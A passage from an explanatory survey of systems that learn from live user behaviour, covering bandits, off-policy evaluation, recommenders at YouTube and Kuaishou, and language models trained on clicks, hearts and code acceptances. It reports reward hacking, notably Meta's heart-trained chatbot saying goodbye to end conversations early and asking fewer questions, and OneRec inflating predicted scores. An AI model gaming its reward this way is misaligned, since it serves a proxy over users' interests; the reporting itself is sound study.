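The loss from exploring also depends on who is visiting. *AdaLinUCB* (Guo, Wang and Liu, 2019) multiplies LinUCB's exploration bonus by a factor that shrinks when a mistake would cause a larger loss, so the program explores more when little is at stake. The paper's examples of what changes the stakes include the holiday season and a customer's purchasing power or loyalty status. A shop that followed this rule would therefore test its uncertain recommendations mostly on its less valuable customers.

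All these sums count clicks, which are only a proxy for what visitors get out of a page. Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, cite a study of online news in which people clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time. The bandit counts every lost click as a loss, even when the reader is no worse off without it.

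### Testing a new policy on old impressions

Exploration also produces records that a company can use to check later policies before deploying them. The usual method is *inverse propensity scoring*, which gives each recorded reward more weight the less likely the old policy was to make that choice.

For example, a site's current policy shows a sports story to a random 90% of sports fans and a random 10% of other visitors. Out of 1,000 fans, 900 see it and 36 click. Out of 1,000 other visitors, 100 see it and 1 clicks. The editors want to know what the click rate would be if everyone saw the story. The raw rate is 37 out of 1,000, or 3.7%, which is too high because fans are half of the visitors but 90% of those who saw the story. Inverse propensity scoring corrects for this by dividing each click by the probability that the visitor was shown the story. The fans' 36 clicks count as 36/0.9 =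 40, and the other click counts as 1/0.1 = 10. That makes 50 clicks from 2,000 visitors, or 2.5%, which is correct if 4% of fans and 1% of other visitors would click.

The general formula, as Agarwal and colleagues write it, is:

ips(π) = (1/N) Σₜ 1{π(xₜ) = aₜ} rₜ / pₜ

N is the number of recorded impressions, π is the new policy, and pₜ is the old policy's probability of choosing aₜ. The indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the new policy would have made the same choice and 0 otherwise, so impressions where the two policies' choices differ add nothing.

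The estimate is right on average, but it can be very noisy. In the example, a single click supplies a fifth of the total. If two of the 100 non-fans had clicked, the estimate would have been 3%, and if none had, 2%. If the old policy had shown them the story one time in a thousand, one click would have counted as 1,000. If it had never shown them the story, no formula could recover their click rate. Levine and colleagues describe this gap in stored data, which a small amount of random exploration closes. Bottou and colleagues reduce the noise by dropping impressions whose weights exceed a cap. This biases the estimate, but they can calculate a limit on the bias.

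A platform can test many policies on one set of records, because each impression provides data on every policy that would have made the same choice. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of policies. By their figures, testing a billion policies takes about as much data as 21 A/B tests.

Bottou and colleagues tried the approach on live advertising at Bing. An advert has to reach a minimum score, the *reserve*, to appear in the prominent position above the search results. For five weeks, Bing multiplied the reserves by a random number on each page, usually between about 0.5 and 1.7, and the team recorded 22 million pages. They used these records to estimate how other reserves would have affected the number of adverts, clicks and revenue. The estimates closely matched the results from a second group of pages, where reserves were about 18%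 lower. To measure the effect of this exploration, the team compared the randomised pages with a third group that had no randomisation. The randomised pages had slightly more prominent adverts, but the differences in clicks and revenue were not statistically significant.

Yahoo!'s front page provided a simpler version of the same check. In May 2009 Yahoo! showed a random sample of visitors a random story from a pool that human editors had selected. Li and colleagues then replayed about 36 million of these impressions to each algorithm. They kept an impression, and let the algorithm learn from the result, only when the algorithm picked the story that the visitor had seen. With K stories in the pool, this keeps one impression in K, and the kept impressions have the same statistical pattern as a live run, provided that visitors don't influence one another.

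In the replay, LinUCB's click rate for the larger group of visitors, who would get the best story known so far, was 1.795 times that of random choice and 12.5% higher than that of an ε-greedy rule that ignored the context. In the smaller group used for exploration, LinUCB beat ε-greedy by 24%. Its advantage also grew when data were scarce. With 1% of the data, a version of LinUCB that shared information between stories beat ε-greedy by 20%.

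The replay exposed no visitor to an untested algorithm, but collecting the data for it had meant showing some visitors random stories. Judging by the same results, they clicked about 37% less often than they would have with ε-greedy. Editors had selected the stories, so the harm was limited to seeing an uninteresting one.

These checks assume that people's habits stay the same. Bottou and colleagues state this condition because their estimates leave out how users and advertisers would react to new reserves. Inaccurate records can also ruin the result. In tests on MSN data, Agarwal and colleagues simulated editors overriding 10% of the program's choices while the log kept the old probabilities. The policy's estimated performance was three times too high.

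### MSN hands over the top story

The Yahoo! replay and the Bing experiment used live exploration, but the published studies did not feed their results back into what users saw. Microsoft's Decision Service, a general system for running contextual bandits described by Agarwal and colleagues, used users' responses to update its live choices. By early 2016 it was choosing stories for all logged-in users of the MSN home page, tens of millions of people.

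Editors selected and ranked the candidates, typically a few dozen at a time. The bandit used the visitor's age, location and reading history to choose which story went in the most prominent slot. MSN set ε at 33%, so about a third of these choices were random. After each impression, the system waited ten minutes for a click before using the result. The wait was the same for every story so that those that attract quick clicks, such as clickbait, wouldn't gain an early advantage. A new version of the policy went live every five minutes.

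MSN first compared the system with its editors' ordering in an A/B test. Over two weeks, clicks rose by more than 25% on one part of the page and by 5.3% on another part that got ten times the traffic. Longer-term measures such as visits per user held steady or improved. When Agarwal and colleagues replayed a full day of data, the bandit overtook the editors' ordering after 65,000 impressions, about a minute's traffic at 1,000 requests a second.

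The MSN deployment passes all four tests for a counterexample. It served real readers, their behaviour was the reward, the policy updated without a person approving each change, and each new version collected the data for the next. The claim, in the form that allows no exceptions, had therefore been false for a decade by 2026. The deployment is much weaker evidence about powerful agents, because its bandit could only choose among stories that editors had approved, and each round of learning took ten minutes.

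While the system runs, the same software can estimate how a safe alternative would have performed on the same visitors. A company could use these estimates to catch a failing policy early and roll it back automatically. When the paper appeared, several companies using the service planned to install alerts based on these estimates, but none had them in production.

Agarwal and colleagues also describe an application outside media. When a cloud computer stops responding, Microsoft's Azure service must decide how long to wait before restarting it. Azure had always waited ten minutes, so its records showed what would have happened after any shorter wait. From these, the team estimated that a contextual policy would cut wasted time by 19%. Once such a policy is live, it sometimes restarts a machine at once, and nobody learns whether the machine would have recovered. The system then needs to explore,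 even though the earlier records were complete.

### Advertising bandits in 2025 and 2026

Current advertising systems still explore on live users. *PinDCO* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, chooses between several versions of each advert with different images, titles and layouts. A neural network predicts which version each user is most likely to click, and an ε-greedy step sometimes overrides the prediction to collect less biased data. Image generators keep adding versions with no track record, which increases the need to explore. In A/B tests the whole system raised the click rate on adverts by 3.09%, and Pinterest launched it. To limit what the system may do for a click, Pinterest lowers the score of tall images, which push other content down the page, unless they attract enough extra clicks to make up for the space.

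After the 66-day experiment, the app store in Rashid and Yoganarasimhan's study let an algorithm choose the number of adverts for each search term, using recent revenue and installs. Over 22 days, the store served 22.3 million users. The algorithm chose for 90% of them, and the store kept the other 10% for exploration, in fixed groups that each always saw the same number of adverts, from one to six. The algorithm's revenue matched that of always showing five adverts, with about 3% more installs. Results for all users together were close to those for the 90%, so exploring on a tenth of users made little difference to overall revenue or installs.

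Rashid and Yoganarasimhan decided against a standard contextual bandit because much of what matters in the market, such as advertisers running out of budget, is hidden from the program. Choosing the number of adverts at random on every search would also have shown each person a varying number, making it impossible to measure how always seeing five changes a user's behaviour over time. Keeping each user in a fixed group preserves that information, which a policy with a longer horizon would need.

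In *Auctions Meet Bandits*, Rashid, Rafieian and Ghili (2025) study an app store that runs Thompson sampling inside its advertising auction. The store needs a quality score for each advert but has no data on new advertisers. Using the store's records, they estimate that setting the amount of exploration separately for each keyword would improve both revenue and efficiency, so the right amount can vary a good deal even within one company.

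*Exploratory creative pre-ranking* (2026) measures how much performance is lost by using Thompson sampling to choose versions of an advert. In a replay of stored data, ranking by Thompson sampling's random draws produced a gain of 8.14%, compared with 9.51% for ranking by the current averages. The difference of 1.37 percentage points overstates the true loss, because exploratory choices can't produce new knowledge in a replay.

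*Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) proposes that companies also use data from completed A/B tests to predict whether a bandit would do better than the fixed design before deciding to adopt one. This would spare some users the bad choices a new bandit makes while it has little data.

### Keeping losses within a share of the baseline

A manager may accept exploration but not an unlimited loss. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, turn this into a constraint. Call the company's existing choice action 0. At every time t, the bandit's total reward so far must satisfy:

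Σₛ₌₁ᵗ r(s, aₛ) ≥ (1 − α) Σₛ₌₁ᵗ r(s, 0)

Here α is the share of the baseline's reward that the company is willing to lose (unrelated to the α in LinUCB). With α at 10%, the bandit's total reward must at every point be at least 90% of what the baseline would have earned, so the bandit can't lose heavily in the first week and make up for it later.

The difference between the two sides works like a budget. If the old advert has a click rate of 2%, the floor is 1.8%, and each showing of the old advert adds 0.2 percentage points to the budget. An untested advert might get no clicks, which would use up 1.8 points per showing, so it takes nine showings of the old advert to offset one of the new. If the alternatives really average 1.5%, the constraint would allow them up to 40% of impressions, far more than the 2% in the earlier example.

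The algorithm, *Conservative UCB*, first finds the action that an ordinary upper confidence bound rule would pick. It then makes a cautious estimate of the budget that would remain after that action. If the estimate is zero or more, it takes the action. Otherwise it takes the old action, which builds up the budget. Wu and colleagues prove that this satisfies the constraint with high probability and that the constraint adds a fixed amount to the worst-case regret, whereas the simpler method of saving up a large budget before exploring multiplies the regret. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the idea to contextual bandits.

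Wu and colleagues' paper uses a fictional company and synthetic experiments, so it isn't evidence that platforms use this constraint. Real platforms use simpler limits. MSN's editors choose the stories and can lock one in place, Pinterest penalises tall adverts, and the app store never shows more than six adverts. *Optimizing Online Advertising with Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) proposes leaving the top slots to the existing system and letting the bandit fill only the lower ones, so that no single search goes badly wrong.

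A constraint on the total doesn't guarantee each person the same protection. With α at 10%, a site could show every tenth visitor a useless page and still meet the constraint, as long as the other nine got the old page. The method also lets good results offset bad ones. That is reasonable for clicks, but bandits have been applied to health and border screening, where a better average doesn't make one person's missed treatment less serious.

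## Recommender systems trained on what viewers do

A bandit choosing among a few dozen news stories can keep a separate record for each one. A video platform may have billions of items, and each person sees only a tiny fraction of them. Its recommender therefore has to estimate how someone will react to a video based on how they reacted to similar videos and how other people reacted to that video.

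### The usual pipeline

Most large platforms recommend in five steps:

1. *Retrieval.* Several fast programs, called candidate generators, each pull a shortlist of items from the catalogue.
2. *Prediction.* A slower model estimates, for each item on the shortlist, the chance that this person will click, finish, like, comment and so on.
3. *Scoring.* A formula combines these estimates into one number.
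4. *Display.* The person sees the items with the highest scores, and the platform records what they do.
5. *Retraining.* The new records go into the data for the next version of the prediction model.

The scoring formula is simple. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, describes the core of most social platforms' rankings as a weighted average of predicted *engagement*, meaning actions such as clicking, watching, liking and commenting:

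score(u, v) = Σₖ wₖ pₖ(u, v) + adjustments

Here pₖ(u, v) is the predicted chance that user u will take action k on item v, and wₖ is the weight the platform gives that action. There can be hundreds of adjustments. Some lower the ranking of suspected spam, and others stop the feed from showing ten similar posts in a row.

Suppose a site gives a finished video a weight of 1, a like 5 and a comment 20. For one viewer, its model predicts a 40% chance of finishing a cookery clip, 4% of liking it and 0.2% of commenting, so the clip scores 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.64. A clip of two neighbours shouting at each other has chances of 30%, 2% and 2%, and scores 0.80, so the site shows that one. If the site halves the weight on comments, the cookery clip wins by 0.62 to 0.60, even though the viewer and the predictions are the same.

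People have usually set these weights by hand. That is hard to do well at Kuaishou, which has hundreds of competing goals for its users, creators and business, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). Kuaishou's system also has to answer more than 400,000 requests a second, each in under half a second, which is one reason for narrowing the catalogue in stages.

The prediction model in this pipeline is trained to predict comments accurately, not to get more of them. If it gives each of a hundred videos a 2% chance of a comment and two of them get one, the predictions match the outcome, and training doesn't push the model to find videos that would get more. The push towards comments comes from the scoring formula, which sorts videos by these predictions. By contrast, reinforcement learning directly raises the probability that a policy will repeat recommendations that were followed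 by a high reward.

Predictors and policies both learn from outcomes. When a predictor's pipeline retrains automatically, yesterday's comments change today's feed without anyone's approval, so the pipeline passes the same four tests as MSN's bandit. But a predictor can only help the platform pursue the viewer actions that someone chose to predict and weight, while a policy can raise its reward in ways nobody listed, such as choosing a video now because of how it will affect what the viewer watches an hour later.

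### YouTube's REINFORCE recommender

Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, describe a policy of this kind that ran on YouTube. It chose from millions of videos. A neural network summarised the viewer's history as a state s, then gave every video a a probability π(a | s). Training used *REINFORCE*, an old and simple reinforcement learning algorithm, which changes the network's parameters in the direction

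Σₜ Rₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The gradient, ∇ log π, is the change that would make recommendation aₜ more likely, and Rₜ is the reward that followed it. A recommendation followed by a lot of viewing therefore becomes much more likely, and one the viewer ignored has no effect. YouTube added up the reward over the next 4 to 10 hours, so a video could be credited with what the viewer watched hours later.

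REINFORCE assumes that the policy being trained also chose the recommendations in the data. At YouTube, earlier versions of the policy and other recommenders had chosen most of them. Suppose ten videos have rewards from 1 to 10, and the old system shows the worst video ten times as often as the best, with the others in between. Without a correction for this mismatch, REINFORCE will learn to recommend each video in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old system showed it. It will pick the best video only 4.5% of the time, and the two with rewards of 5 and 6 about 13.6% of the time each.

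The *off-policy correction* multiplies each term by π(a | s)/β(a | s), where β is the old systems' probability of making that recommendation. As in inverse propensity scoring, recommendations that the old systems seldom made get more weight. The YouTube team couldn't log β because it didn't control many of the other recommenders, so it trained a second part of the network to estimate β. In a simulation of the ten videos, the corrected policy found the best one.

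The weights can become very large. An exact correction would also multiply in the ratios for all later recommendations, and ten ratios of 2 give a weight of 1,024. Chen and colleagues kept only the ratio for the current recommendation and capped it at about 20, which adds some bias but reduces noise. When they raised the cap to about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) goes back to multiplying ratios over several steps, for an agent that can train only on records collected in advance.

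YouTube also shows a whole page of videos. A policy trained to pick the single best video puts nearly all its probability on that one and no longer distinguishes the second best from the rest. The team therefore multiplied each update by K(1 − π)^(K−1), where π is the probability that the policy picks the video and K was set to 16. This factor is close to 16 for a video that the policy almost never picks, 0.56 for one that it picks 20% of the time, and nearly zero at 50%. Once a good video is likely to make the page, training almost stops raising its probability, which leaves some for other videos.

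Chen and colleagues rejected ε-greedy exploration as "not viable", because a random pick from all of YouTube would probably be inappropriate for the viewer. MSN could make a third of its choices at random because editors had approved every story. YouTube kept the most probable videos on each page and filled the remaining places by sampling from others that the policy already rated highly. This randomness caused no significant change in viewing time. Viewing time rose by 0.07% when a model also trained on the resulting data, which came from 5% of users.

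The off-policy correction nearly tripled the share of nominations from outside the old model's favourites. It had no significant effect on viewing time, but people watched 0.53% more videos. The team took this as a sign of more enjoyment, though it could equally mean that people were abandoning videos sooner. The correction for whole pages then raised viewing time by 0.85% and lowered the number of videos watched by 0.16%, which the team also counted as an improvement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the gains can't be added together, because each improved system became the control for the next test.

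The policy trained continuously on events less than 24 hours old, and its new versions went back to users, so this was also a live loop. But its influence was limited because it was one of many candidate generators, and a separate ranking model decided what viewers saw.

### OneRec writes its recommendations

Kuaishou's OneRec replaces most of the pipeline with one model that works much like a language model. Each video has a three-token code, and each token has 8,192 possible values. The first token describes the video broadly, and the next two narrow the description. Given a person's viewing history, the model generates a code one token at a time, and the system looks up the matching video.

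The first version learned from stored records of what people had watched, and then from a reward model, a separate neural network trained on real clicks, likes and viewing times. For this second stage, the recommender generated 512 recommendations for each of a random 1% of users, and the reward model scored them. Each score was a prediction, so nobody had to watch the recommended video. By the second of the four tests, this reinforcement learning therefore doesn't count as training on consequences.

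The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Kuaishou then replaced the predicted reward with a measured one. Kuaishou compares how long a person plays a video with how long the same person has played other videos of similar length. Using the number of seconds played would be simpler, but it would favour long videos, because a bored viewer may watch a full minute of a ten-minute video but can't watch more than 20 seconds of a 20-second clip without replaying it.

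The system first sorts the videos in the person's history into groups by length, and the groups get wider as the videos get longer. If each group covered a doubling, for example, one would hold videos of 16 to 32 seconds and the next those of 32 to 64. It then calculates

q = (number of past videos in the group that played no longer than this one) / (number of past videos in the group)

Suppose someone plays a 30-second clip for 25 seconds. Their history has 20 clips in the same group, and they played 18 of those for 25 seconds or less, so q is 18/20, or 0.9. In each batch of training data, the videos in the top quarter by q get a reward of +1. A video the person explicitly disliked gets −1, whatever its playing time, and everything else gets 0 and drops out of training.

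Training makes the +1 videos more likely for similar viewers and the −1 videos less likely. The −1 videos can make training unstable, because ordinary methods scale each update by 1/π, where π is the probability the model gives the video. If a −1 video has a probability of 0.001, its update is multiplied by a thousand, even though the model would rarely have recommended it. Kuaishou's method, *Gradient-Bounded Policy Optimization*, scales the updates for −1 videos by no more than 1/(1 − π), which is almost exactly 1 in this example.

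### Learning from its own recommendations

By the time Kuaishou tested this reward, OneRec was choosing videos for about a quarter of the company's traffic, so the engineers could compare two sources of training data. One group's model learned only from reactions to videos that the old pipeline had recommended. The other group's model learned from about the same number of examples, but some of them were reactions to OneRec's own recommendations. Both models used the new reward, and the table shows the changes on the main Kuaishou app relative to the first version of OneRec.

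| Metric | Old pipeline's samples only | With OneRec's own samples |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.165% | +0.227% |
| Time watching videos | +1.054% | +0.648% |
| Videos viewed | −0.901% | +0.716% |
| Likes | −0.186% | +2.897% |
| Comments | −4.982% | +6.392% |
| Shares | −2.162% | +3.426% |

When OneRec was trained only on the old pipeline's samples, people watched for longer but commented and shared less. Adding OneRec's own samples turned most of the losses into gains. One likely reason is that the old pipeline's records don't include viewers' reactions to recommendations that only OneRec would make, so OneRec's mistakes go uncorrected. Levine and colleagues identified the same weakness in stored data. Another possible reason is that Kuaishou couldn't recover the old pipeline's probabilities and left out the correction that YouTube had used.

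Some of the added data were *on-policy*, meaning that the version of OneRec that trained on them had also produced them. The rest came from other versions.

The result for comments may vary by several points from one test to the next, since comments rose by only 0.944% in a later test with the same reward and the same mix of samples. Still, the contrast was very similar on Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app, where comments fell by 4.860% with the old samples and rose by 5.067% with the new ones. The effect on time in the app is less clear. Kuaishou regards a change of 0.1% as statistically significant, and the two groups differed by 0.19 percentage points on Kuaishou Lite but only 0.06 on the main app.

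For the final test, Kuaishou ran a larger model on 5% of traffic for a week, in apps with 400 million daily users. The model's only reinforcement learning reward was the one based on real feedback. Compared with the first version of OneRec, it increased time in the app by 0.467% on Kuaishou and 0.741% on Kuaishou Lite. It increased comments by 5.394% and 5.013%, and a seven-day measure of retention by less than 0.1% on both. The new version also had a different architecture and a longer memory of each user, so these gains don't measure the effect of live feedback alone.

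OneRec-V2 handled only about a quarter of the requests within that 5%. In a separate test, Kuaishou let it handle every request for another 1% of traffic. Comments on the main app rose by 29.2%, but views of newly uploaded videos fell by 44.7% there and by 36.7% on Kuaishou Lite. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* acknowledges this as a critical challenge.

The reward could produce such a fall because it depends only on how long this viewer plays this video. A new video has no record, so recommending it is risky, and the reward doesn't increase for finding out whether the video is good, which would help other viewers later, or for giving a new creator an audience. The loss mainly affected people who upload videos, and none of the measures of viewers' engagement would have revealed it. Kuaishou found it because it also counted views of new videos, which served as a guardrail metric.

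### Does real feedback prevent reward hacking?

Kuaishou's engineers say they dropped the reward model partly because of reward hacking, and they argue that rewards based on user feedback avoid it. They had seen a mild case in an experiment with the first version, where the reward was a model's prediction of whether people would watch a video. Letting the policy learn from its own latest outputs raised the predicted score by 5.61% but time in the app by only 0.04%, so the policy had mostly learned to raise the predicted score.

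Rewarding a policy for real viewer behaviour prevents it from exploiting a reward model's errors. Suppose a reward model has wrongly learned that people love videos with bright yellow captions. A policy trained on its scores will fill the feed with these videos, and the scores will stay high even as viewers swipe past. If the reward is measured playing time instead, those swipes lower it immediately.

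But playing time is still a proxy metric. A clip that promises an amazing ending and never delivers it may keep people watching to the last second, and it then gets a reward of +1 unless they press "dislike". The reward correctly records that they watched, and no model has made a prediction error. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* acknowledges that its reward links short-term behaviour to long-term value by a fixed rule and doesn't optimise long-term value directly.

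Kuaishou's own comparison of the two rewards supports the same conclusion. On the main app, the policy trained on real feedback raised time in the app by 0.299% and comments by 0.944%. The policy trained on the reward model, which combined many kinds of action, raised time in the app by 0.269% and comments by 15.472%. Each policy did best on what its reward emphasised. This suggests that real feedback does not simply reveal what people want, since the policy trained on it produced much less of nearly everything except viewing.

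Push notifications are a clearer example because the proxy is cruder. *HGenPush* (Liang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that chooses which videos Kuaishou promotes in these notifications. Clicks are real behaviour, recorded without a reward model. Yet the paper reports that relying solely on clicks leads to clickbait, because a click shows that the notification was enticing but gives little information about the video.

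Their remedy is to reward what people do in the app after the click. For each video watched in that session, the system adds up points:

- +2 for a proper viewing, a visit to the creator's profile or time spent in the comments
- +1 for a like, follow, share or comment
- −2 for giving up on the video quickly
- −5 for a dislike
- −10 for reporting the video

A video that someone watches properly and likes gets 3 points, and one that they quickly abandon and report gets −12. The system then compares each video's points with the session average, and training favours those above it. In a live test, adding this reward to training on clicks raised the proportion of videos watched to the end by 0.90% and sharing by 7.57%. Liang and colleagues didn't measure clickbait directly, so the evidence for their diagnosis is that viewers' behaviour after the click improved when the reward included that behaviour.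 The new reward also has loopholes. For example, time spent in the comments earns 2 points whether the viewer is enjoying a joke or arguing angrily.

YouTube made a similar change in 2012, from maximising clicks to maximising watch time. According to Cunningham, clicks fell at first and retention later rose. Cunningham compares ranking by engagement to selling apples only by their looks, which would fill the shops with beautiful, bland apples.

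The people who supply a recommender's content will find such tricks even if its training doesn't. In a simple model by Cunningham, honest publishers choose their most clickable headlines from the true ones, while dishonest publishers choose from all possible headlines. Readers learn to distrust headlines that sound too good, but they can't tell exactly which are false. In equilibrium, every headline below a certain level of appeal is true, but half are false at twice that level and two thirds are false at three times that level. Ranking by clicks then favours the false headlines even if the click predictions are accurate.

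Kuaishou had this problem with accounts that mass-produce recycled clips, which it calls viral content farms. According to the *OneRec Technical Report*, the first version of OneRec showed significantly more of their videos than the old system did unless a filter removed them. The engineers cut the reward for these videos whenever their share of recommendations exceeded a limit, which reduced their exposure by 9.59% with no loss of viewing time. Engineers can only make this kind of correction after someone has noticed the problem.

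### Videos made for the viewer

All these systems choose from things that people have already made. OneRec, for example, picks a video by generating a code of three tokens, each with 8,192 possible values. This allows about 550 billion codes, far more than the number of videos on Kuaishou, so most codes match no video. After reinforcement learning, more than half of the codes that the first version generated were invalid. The engineers treated these as errors and added a reward for valid codes, which raised the valid share to 95%.

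*Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, used in Kuaishou's advertising, that generates a new video when no existing one matches the code predicted for a viewer. A recommender first predicts this code, which represents what the viewer would like, with some tokens for content and others for style. A language model turns the code and product details into instructions for each shot. Three AI agents then plan the pictures, sound and effects, and use other models to produce them. In the paper's example, the system infers that a woman aged 25 to 34 is interested in baby care and good-value shopping, and makes an advert to match those interests.

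The training objective has the form of a reward with penalties:

R = R_feedback − Σ λ_c max(0, τ_c − R_c)

R_feedback combines real clicks, likes and purchases with predictions from existing ranking models, because the real signals are sparse and slow to arrive. The reward also includes two constraints, one on video quality and one on how well the video matches the predicted interest. A video loses reward if its score R_c falls below the threshold τ_c, and the multiplier λ_c changes during training according to how badly the system violates the constraint. This resembles the constrained optimisation that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues proposed for safety. But the quality score covers things such as steady images, synchronised sound and readable subtitles, and neither constraint measures whether an advert is truthful or whether buyers are happy with their purchase.

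In live tests, the full system raised advertising revenue by 1.870% over Kuaishou's existing generative recommender. Cheng and colleagues credit this gain to the personalised videos. But using the new codes alone to choose from existing adverts had already raised revenue by 0.902%, which leaves about one percentage point for making new videos.

A recommender with a fixed catalogue can only show items that people have already made, and the platform can limit the harm from its worst choice by removing items. Once the system also makes the videos, the platform can't check everything it might show before training starts. A system that used to select misleading adverts can now, with the same reward, make them, tailoring the script and music to a type of viewer that no human advertiser had thought of.

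The system is currently too slow to generate videos on demand. It predicts a code in about a tenth of a second but takes about three minutes to make a video, so viewers get a stored video that fits their code, or the nearest match while a new one waits in the queue. Most of the process of turning reactions into new content therefore runs in the background, and the delay would allow a company to check each video before anyone sees it. Cheng and colleagues plan to remove the delay and generate videos on demand.

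## Language models trained on the reactions of live users

Like Kuaishou's video generator, a chatbot has no fixed catalogue that anyone could check in advance. Developers have usually improved chatbots by training them on the opinions of people paid to compare replies. Since 2025, several companies have published accounts of training language models on what users do. These accounts differ most in how quickly one user's reaction can change what the next user gets. Meta needed a separate training project to make such a change, while Cursor, which makes a code editor, needs a few hours.

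### Old clicks as a reward for writing adverts

Meta offers Facebook's advertisers a tool that rewrites their adverts. For example, a bookshop owner types a line inviting people to spend the weekend with a new book, a language model suggests variations, and the owner picks up to five versions to run. Early versions of the model learned to imitate curated examples, and their training did not depend on whether anybody clicked.

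Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a successor called AdLlama, which they trained on click rates. Many advertisers had already run the same advert with several different texts, keeping the image, title and audience the same. The team paired these texts and labelled the one with the higher click rate as the winner. They then trained a reward model on the pairs, using a standard formula for contests:

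P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the score that the reward model gives a text. Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a text that leads by 1 point has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions fit the recorded winners as closely as possible. The team also tried predicting each text's click rate directly, but that reward model was worse at ranking similar texts.

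In the second stage AdLlama wrote adverts, the reward model scored them, and training raised the average value of

r(x, y) − β KL(π, π_ref) − α length(y)

where x is the advertiser's text and y is AdLlama's version. The KL term measures how far AdLlama's writing has moved from that of the model it started as, and β sets the penalty for moving. The last term penalises long adverts. The team added it because the model tended to write too much, which may have been a mild case of reward hacking.

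For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 advertisers in the United States either AdLlama or the latest imitation model. AdLlama raised click rates by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations of their adverts. Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, so some of the gain may have come from having more variations.

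AdLlama learned from recorded clicks, but not in a live loop. Those clicks were reactions to texts that people had written before the tool existed. No Facebook user saw AdLlama's adverts while it trained. Instead, a reward model predicted how users would react, as in the first version of OneRec. The clicks that its adverts later attracted over ten weeks were not used to train it further. Jiang and colleagues describe the method as a single round of offline reinforcement learning. They suggest repeatedly training the model on the results of AI-written adverts, which would let it explore kinds of advert that the old records don't contain.

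Click rates are also a proxy metric here. Advertisers mostly want sales, but too few people buy for sales to give a usable signal.

### Hearts as a reward for a chatbot

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a closer connection between a model and its users. The training data came from Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, so people were reacting to replies from earlier versions of the same product. Users can press and hold a reply to add a heart, and they do so for about one reply in a thousand.

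The team chose hearts partly because people who give them tend to come back. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. For thumbs-up ratings, the figure was 5%. The team adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but this is still a correlation. As with crashes in Office 365, differences between users may explain part of it, since people who enjoy chatting to a machine might give more hearts and return more often, whatever it replies.

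A reward model learned from a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. The team then trained three versions of Llama, Meta's language model, using this reward model and two others that scored helpfulness and safety. The three versions differed only in the weight given to hearts. Each answered at least a million prompts in a live A/B test.

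| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | none (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase at the highest weight is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 9.7% increase at the lower weight is less certain, with a confidence interval from about 0.7% to 19%. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The most visible change in the replies was a more cheerful tone.

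The last column of the table shows a reward hack. People often add a heart as a conversation ends, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. A good conversation leads to both a farewell and a heart, but saying goodbye early doesn't improve the conversation. The version with the highest weight on hearts began ending conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

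The reward model also had less visible faults. It sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom reward a chatbot for refusing a request, and it was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Filtering the training data barely reduced the bias against refusals, so Meta relied on the separate safety score to counteract it. Safety scores still fell in both versions trained on hearts.

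A heart, like a thumbs-up, is a borderline case of an outcome. The training was also indirect, because the model learned from predicted hearts, and the paper reports only one round. But a company could easily repeat the process using users' reactions to each new version, which would create a live but slow feedback loop.

### A code completion model that updates every two hours

Cursor's editor includes a model called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor. If the model shows a suggestion, the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day.

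The model also has to know when to show nothing. A wrong suggestion breaks the programmer's concentration, and sometimes even a perfect model couldn't tell what they are about to do. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, dealt with this in 2022 by adding a second, much simpler model that hid suggestions scoring below 15%. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor put the decision into the reward. In their simplified version, the model gets:

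- 0.75 if the programmer accepts the suggestion
- −0.25 if the programmer rejects it
- 0 if it shows nothing

If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance is worth 0.15 on average, so the model should show it. One with a 10% chance is worth −0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing. Cursor could set any other threshold t by using rewards of 1 − t and −t. The model never has to output an estimate of p, because training simply makes well-rewarded choices more likely. The real reward also takes into account the size of the suggestion and whether the model can go on to suggest edits elsewhere in the code.

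Cursor's training method belongs to the same family as YouTube's REINFORCE. YouTube had to reweight data from older systems, whereas Cursor releases each new version to users and collects on-policy data from it. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which Cursor handles 25 to 33 million requests.

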